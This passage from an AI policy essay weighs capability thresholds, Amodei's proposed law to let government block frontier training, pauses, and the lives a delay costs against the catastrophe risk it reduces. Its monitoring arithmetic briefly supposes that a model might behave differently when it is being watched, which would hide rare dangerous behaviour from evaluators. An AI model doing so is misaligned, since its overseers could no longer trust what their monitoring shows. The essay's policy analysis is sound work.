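Capability thresholds are easier to test, but developers don't always specify what result would cross them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a biology exercise in which graders estimated that participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 remained below its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but he asks what number would have changed the decision. He calls such judgements "a function of vibes", although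 he thinks they are usually good. Anthropic also revised two of its thresholds for the August report. The new wording may well be better, but a threshold does little to constrain a developer that can rewrite it as its models approach it.

### The power to block a model

Amodei's November 2026 plan would move some of these decisions out of the company. He proposes a law requiring developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give evaluators access similar to employees'. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve alignment. As an experiment, it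 will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to look for problems. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100 million tasks, and its developer runs a million closely monitored tasks a day. The chance of seeing the behaviour is about 13% in 14 days and 59% in 90 days, assuming that the monitors recognise it and the model doesn't behave differently because it is being monitored.

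A law that lets officials block training has to specify who must prove what. If developers had to prove that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, Butler and Finelli's argument suggests that none could, and the power would amount to a ban. Officials who had to prove that a model is dangerous could rarely act before it did harm. A workable law would have to rely partly on things an inspector can check, such as whether the weights are secure, how much of the model's work the developer monitors, and whether the developer has explained every known incident. Britain's rule on reasonably practicable precautions works in much the same way.

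David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge has some force, because audits and resident evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new competitor, and a company that helps to write the tests may write ones it can pass. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs. Amodei opposes weakening liability, and says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Legislators could deal with much of the problem by exempting developers of less capable models and having the government choose and pay the evaluators. That would also be better than letting a developer edit a tester's summary.

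Others think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race by racing to lead the industry so that it can set an example. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports on a state bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

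The case for a ban is stronger for these models than for the service that gave 20,000 wrong answers a day. Regulators could count that service's harms and compare them with its benefits, and its provider could correct mistakes later. If nobody can estimate the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, a developer can't meet the burden of justification. Supporters of a ban still have to explain how it would bind developers in other countries. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and warns against letting authoritarian states build the technology first.

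### The cost of waiting

Delay can also cause deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, though he also argues for slowing down.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more capable AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, and a six-week delay in deployment would postpone that benefit by six weeks. About 69,000 more people would then die because of the delay. If the catastrophe it guards against would kill a billion people, the delay saves more lives than it loses when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 14,000. Someone who thinks the risk is already as low as one in a million should oppose the delay, because it could not lower the risk by that much. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% should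 support it if six weeks of work would remove even a hundredth of that risk.

A developer can delay its next model while keeping the current one available. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which refuses some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted people and organisations. A laboratory looking for a cancer drug could therefore keep using a powerful model during a pause in training, and would lose only what the next model could have added.
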